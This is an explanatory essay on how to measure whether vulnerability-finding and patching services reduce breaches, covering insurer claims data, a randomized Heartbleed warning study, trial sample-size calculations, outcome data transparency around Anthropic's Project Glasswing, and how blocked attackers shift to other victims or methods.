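Similarly, in Coalition's 2025 data, companies with a VPN (a common kind of remote-access gateway) whose login page was visible on the internet were three to four times as likely to have an incident. Company size must explain some of this, because larger companies are more likely to have a VPN and also have more claims. But part of the effect is surely real, since VPNs were the compromised technology in 59 percent of the ransomware cases where Coalition could confirm which technology was compromised.

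Trends over time can be just as misleading, because they can make good security look useless. The insurer Coalition argues in *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) that more tools and spending aren't making businesses safer, because incidents are twice as likely as five years ago. Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations patched more in 2025 and still fell behind. But attackers were also more active, and losses might have been worse without the extra tools and patches.

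### A warning sent at random

Randomly choosing who gets help avoids these problems. Durumeric and colleagues did this in 2014 with Heartbleed, a flaw in the software that encrypts much of the web's traffic, and reported the results in *The Matter of Heartbleed*. Weeks after the flaw became public, they scanned the internet for servers that were still vulnerable, randomly split the people responsible for them into two groups, and emailed one group first. About eight days later, 39.5 percent of the warned group had started patching, compared with 26.8 percent of the other group.

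Careful administrators were equally likely to be in either group, so the warning itself almost certainly caused the difference. The researchers were academics with no product to sell. The study is good evidence that telling people about a specific flaw gets more of them to patch it, which supports one part of what QuiltWorks and the insurers do. It didn't measure break-ins, and most of the warned group still hadn't patched.

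### How many firms a fair trial needs

Measuring break-ins takes far more firms, because break-ins are rare. Suppose a trial gives the service to one random group and not to another, and the service really does cut yearly breaches from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. The usual standard is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect (80 percent power) and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is none. Those choices correspond to the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the formula for the size of each group:

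n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 10,800

The trial needs about 10,800 firms in each group, or 21,600 in all, for a year. The expected number of breaches would be 216 in one group and 162 in the other. With 1,000 firms in each group, the expected numbers would be 20 and 15, a difference that often arises by chance.

| Yearly breaches fall from 2% to | Firms needed in each group |
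|---|---|
| 1% | 2,300 |
| 1.5% | 10,800 |
| 1.8% | 73,000 |

CrowdStrike has too few large corporate clients for such a trial, since even the whole Fortune 500 would be too small a sample. Glasswing is also too small. At an annual breach rate of 2 percent, its roughly 200 organisations would have about four breaches a year in total. QuiltWorks might reach enough small businesses through distributors, and Coalition certainly has enough policyholders, with 100,000.

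Even Coalition would struggle to run a large enough trial, because so few claims begin with an exploited flaw. Suppose a service halved the share of clients who have a ransomware claim of that kind each year, from 0.12 percent to 0.06 percent. A trial that counted only those claims would need about 39,000 firms in each group. Counting every claim, including email fraud, would raise that to about 650,000, because the unrelated claims would make the same small improvement harder to detect.

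### Getting an answer sooner

QuiltWorks could gather some of this evidence from its own waiting list. Suppose 12,000 small firms sign up and the partners can assess only 1,000 a month. If the partners chose the order by lottery, they could compare firms that had the service with firms still waiting, in the same month and under the same attacks. No firm would lose a place it would otherwise have had. Over a year, this would give roughly 6,000 firm-years with the service and 6,000 without it. The chance of detecting a fall in the annual breach rate from 2 to 1.5 percent would be only slightly better than even, but a second year of sign-ups would improve it.

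An insurer could instead offer the service free to a random selection of its clients and compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. The comparison has to include clients who decline, or careful firms will again select themselves into the group being measured. Including them makes the measured effect smaller. If only 30 percent accept, a service that cuts their risk by half a percentage point cuts the whole group's average risk by 0.15 points, and the trial needs about 132,000 firms in each group to detect that. It would be better to ask for volunteers first, then randomly choose half of them to get the service now and give it to the rest next year.

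The fastest option is to measure exposure windows instead of breaches. If firms without the service fix 40 percent of their urgent flaws within 30 days, and the service raises that to 50 percent, the arithmetic changes completely. To keep it simple, take one urgent flaw from each firm:

n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 385

A trial with 385 firms in each group could have a result within a couple of months. Someone other than the vendor would need to rescan the systems, because a flaw marked "fixed" may still be open. Fixing flaws sooner prevents break-ins only if attackers want to use those flaws, so it would make sense to count flaws they are already using. The insurers could then follow the same firms' claims for several years.

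A trial of whether the coalitions reduce breaches could use existing technology. The likely obstacle is that a vendor with a growing business has little to gain from a trial that might show little or no effect. An insurer has more reason to pay for one because it needs the result to set premiums.

### Data that outsiders can't check

Until somebody runs a trial, the public has to rely on the organisations' own figures. Schneier (2026) objected to this in June in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He was glad that the project was finding flaws but pointed out that almost none had been patched, and thought there was "something fishy about the data". He called it a big problem that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. One of his readers, Chris Drake, sensibly replied that Schneier couldn't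 be sure of that without the data either.

Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it couldn't fully describe its partners' findings without putting users at risk. It published totals and a few examples instead, and promised much more detail once patches were widely installed.

Anthropic is right to withhold the technical details of unpatched flaws. It has since answered part of Schneier's objection through its public ledger. According to VulnCheck, 7,349 of the 37,966 findings (19.4 percent) were public by 2 November. Outsiders have used the ledger to question Anthropic's numbers, which is a good use of it. For the rest, Anthropic could let an independent auditor pick a random sample, check it in confidence and publish only the percentage of findings that proved real.

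Publishing figures on outcomes wouldn't endanger users, so that danger doesn't explain why there are none. An attacker would learn nothing useful from the total number of break-ins at 200 organisations, the median number of days they took to install a fix, or QuiltWorks clients' repair times. A combined figure would also hide who had been breached, something companies dislike admitting.

### Where blocked attackers go

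A service can make its clients safer without reducing the total number of breaches if attackers turn to other victims. Suppose a gang has enough people for 50 break-ins a month and can see 500 open gateways. If a coalition closes 100 of them, the gang still breaks into 50 firms, all outside the coalition. But if the gang has tools that can attack every open gateway, closing 100 prevents 100 break-ins.

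The Akira ransomware gang's 2025 campaign was closer to attacking every gateway. At-Bay found that the gang chose victims because they used SonicWall remote-access equipment, whatever their size or industry, and that many attacks went from entry to ransomware in hours or minutes. AI will probably lead more gangs to attack this way, because it reduces the labour each break-in takes. There would be more attacks overall, but a firm that fixed a weakness would be less likely to divert attackers to another firm.

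Attackers can also stay with the same victim and find another way in. VPNs were the entry point in 38 percent of At-Bay's ransomware cases in 2023 and 73 percent in 2025. Over the same period email disappeared as an entry point, which At-Bay credits partly to better filters, but ransomware claims still became about 19 percent more frequent. At-Bay concludes that "attackers go where the openings are," but Akira's campaign accounts for much of the shift to VPNs, so the blocked email attacks may not have caused it.

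If patching improves, attackers can still use stolen passwords. Claims Journal's *Cyber Claims Data Shows ‘New Economics’ of Cybercrime* (2026) reports Resilience's finding that password-stealing malware harvested more than 2 billion credentials, and that investigators often saw such malware at victims before the ransomware arrived. In Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026), 43.9 percent of the incidents that the company handled in 2025 began with a valid account that lacked multi-factor authentication, and 24.6 percent with an exploited flaw. Verizon found that exploited flaws were more common than stolen passwords, so the order depends on whose cases one counts. Many cases are also hard to classify. According to the SANS Institute, Mandiant found that 30 percent of intrusions began with access gained by an earlier intruder, up from 15 percent, and that intruder could have used either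 method.

Suppose that 25 of every 100 break-ins begin with a flaw, and that better repairs block half of these, or 12.5 break-ins. If 40 percent of the blocked attackers (an invented share) get in with a stolen password instead, 5 of the 12.5 break-ins happen anyway. The total falls by 7.5 percent, but a vendor that counted only break-ins through flaws would report a 50 percent reduction. Counting only break-ins through flaws keeps a trial to a manageable size but misses the attackers who switched. A hospital can make switching harder by requiring multi-factor authentication for every remote login.

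A trial would detect almost none of the attackers who move on to other firms, because they would spread out over millions of businesses and very few would hit the comparison group. The trial could correctly find that the service protects its clients but miss the harm to everyone else. By contrast, a trial would underestimate the benefit of repairs to shared software, because the comparison firms get them too. For example, when wolfSSL's maintainers fix a flaw that Anthropic reported, firms in both groups get the patch.
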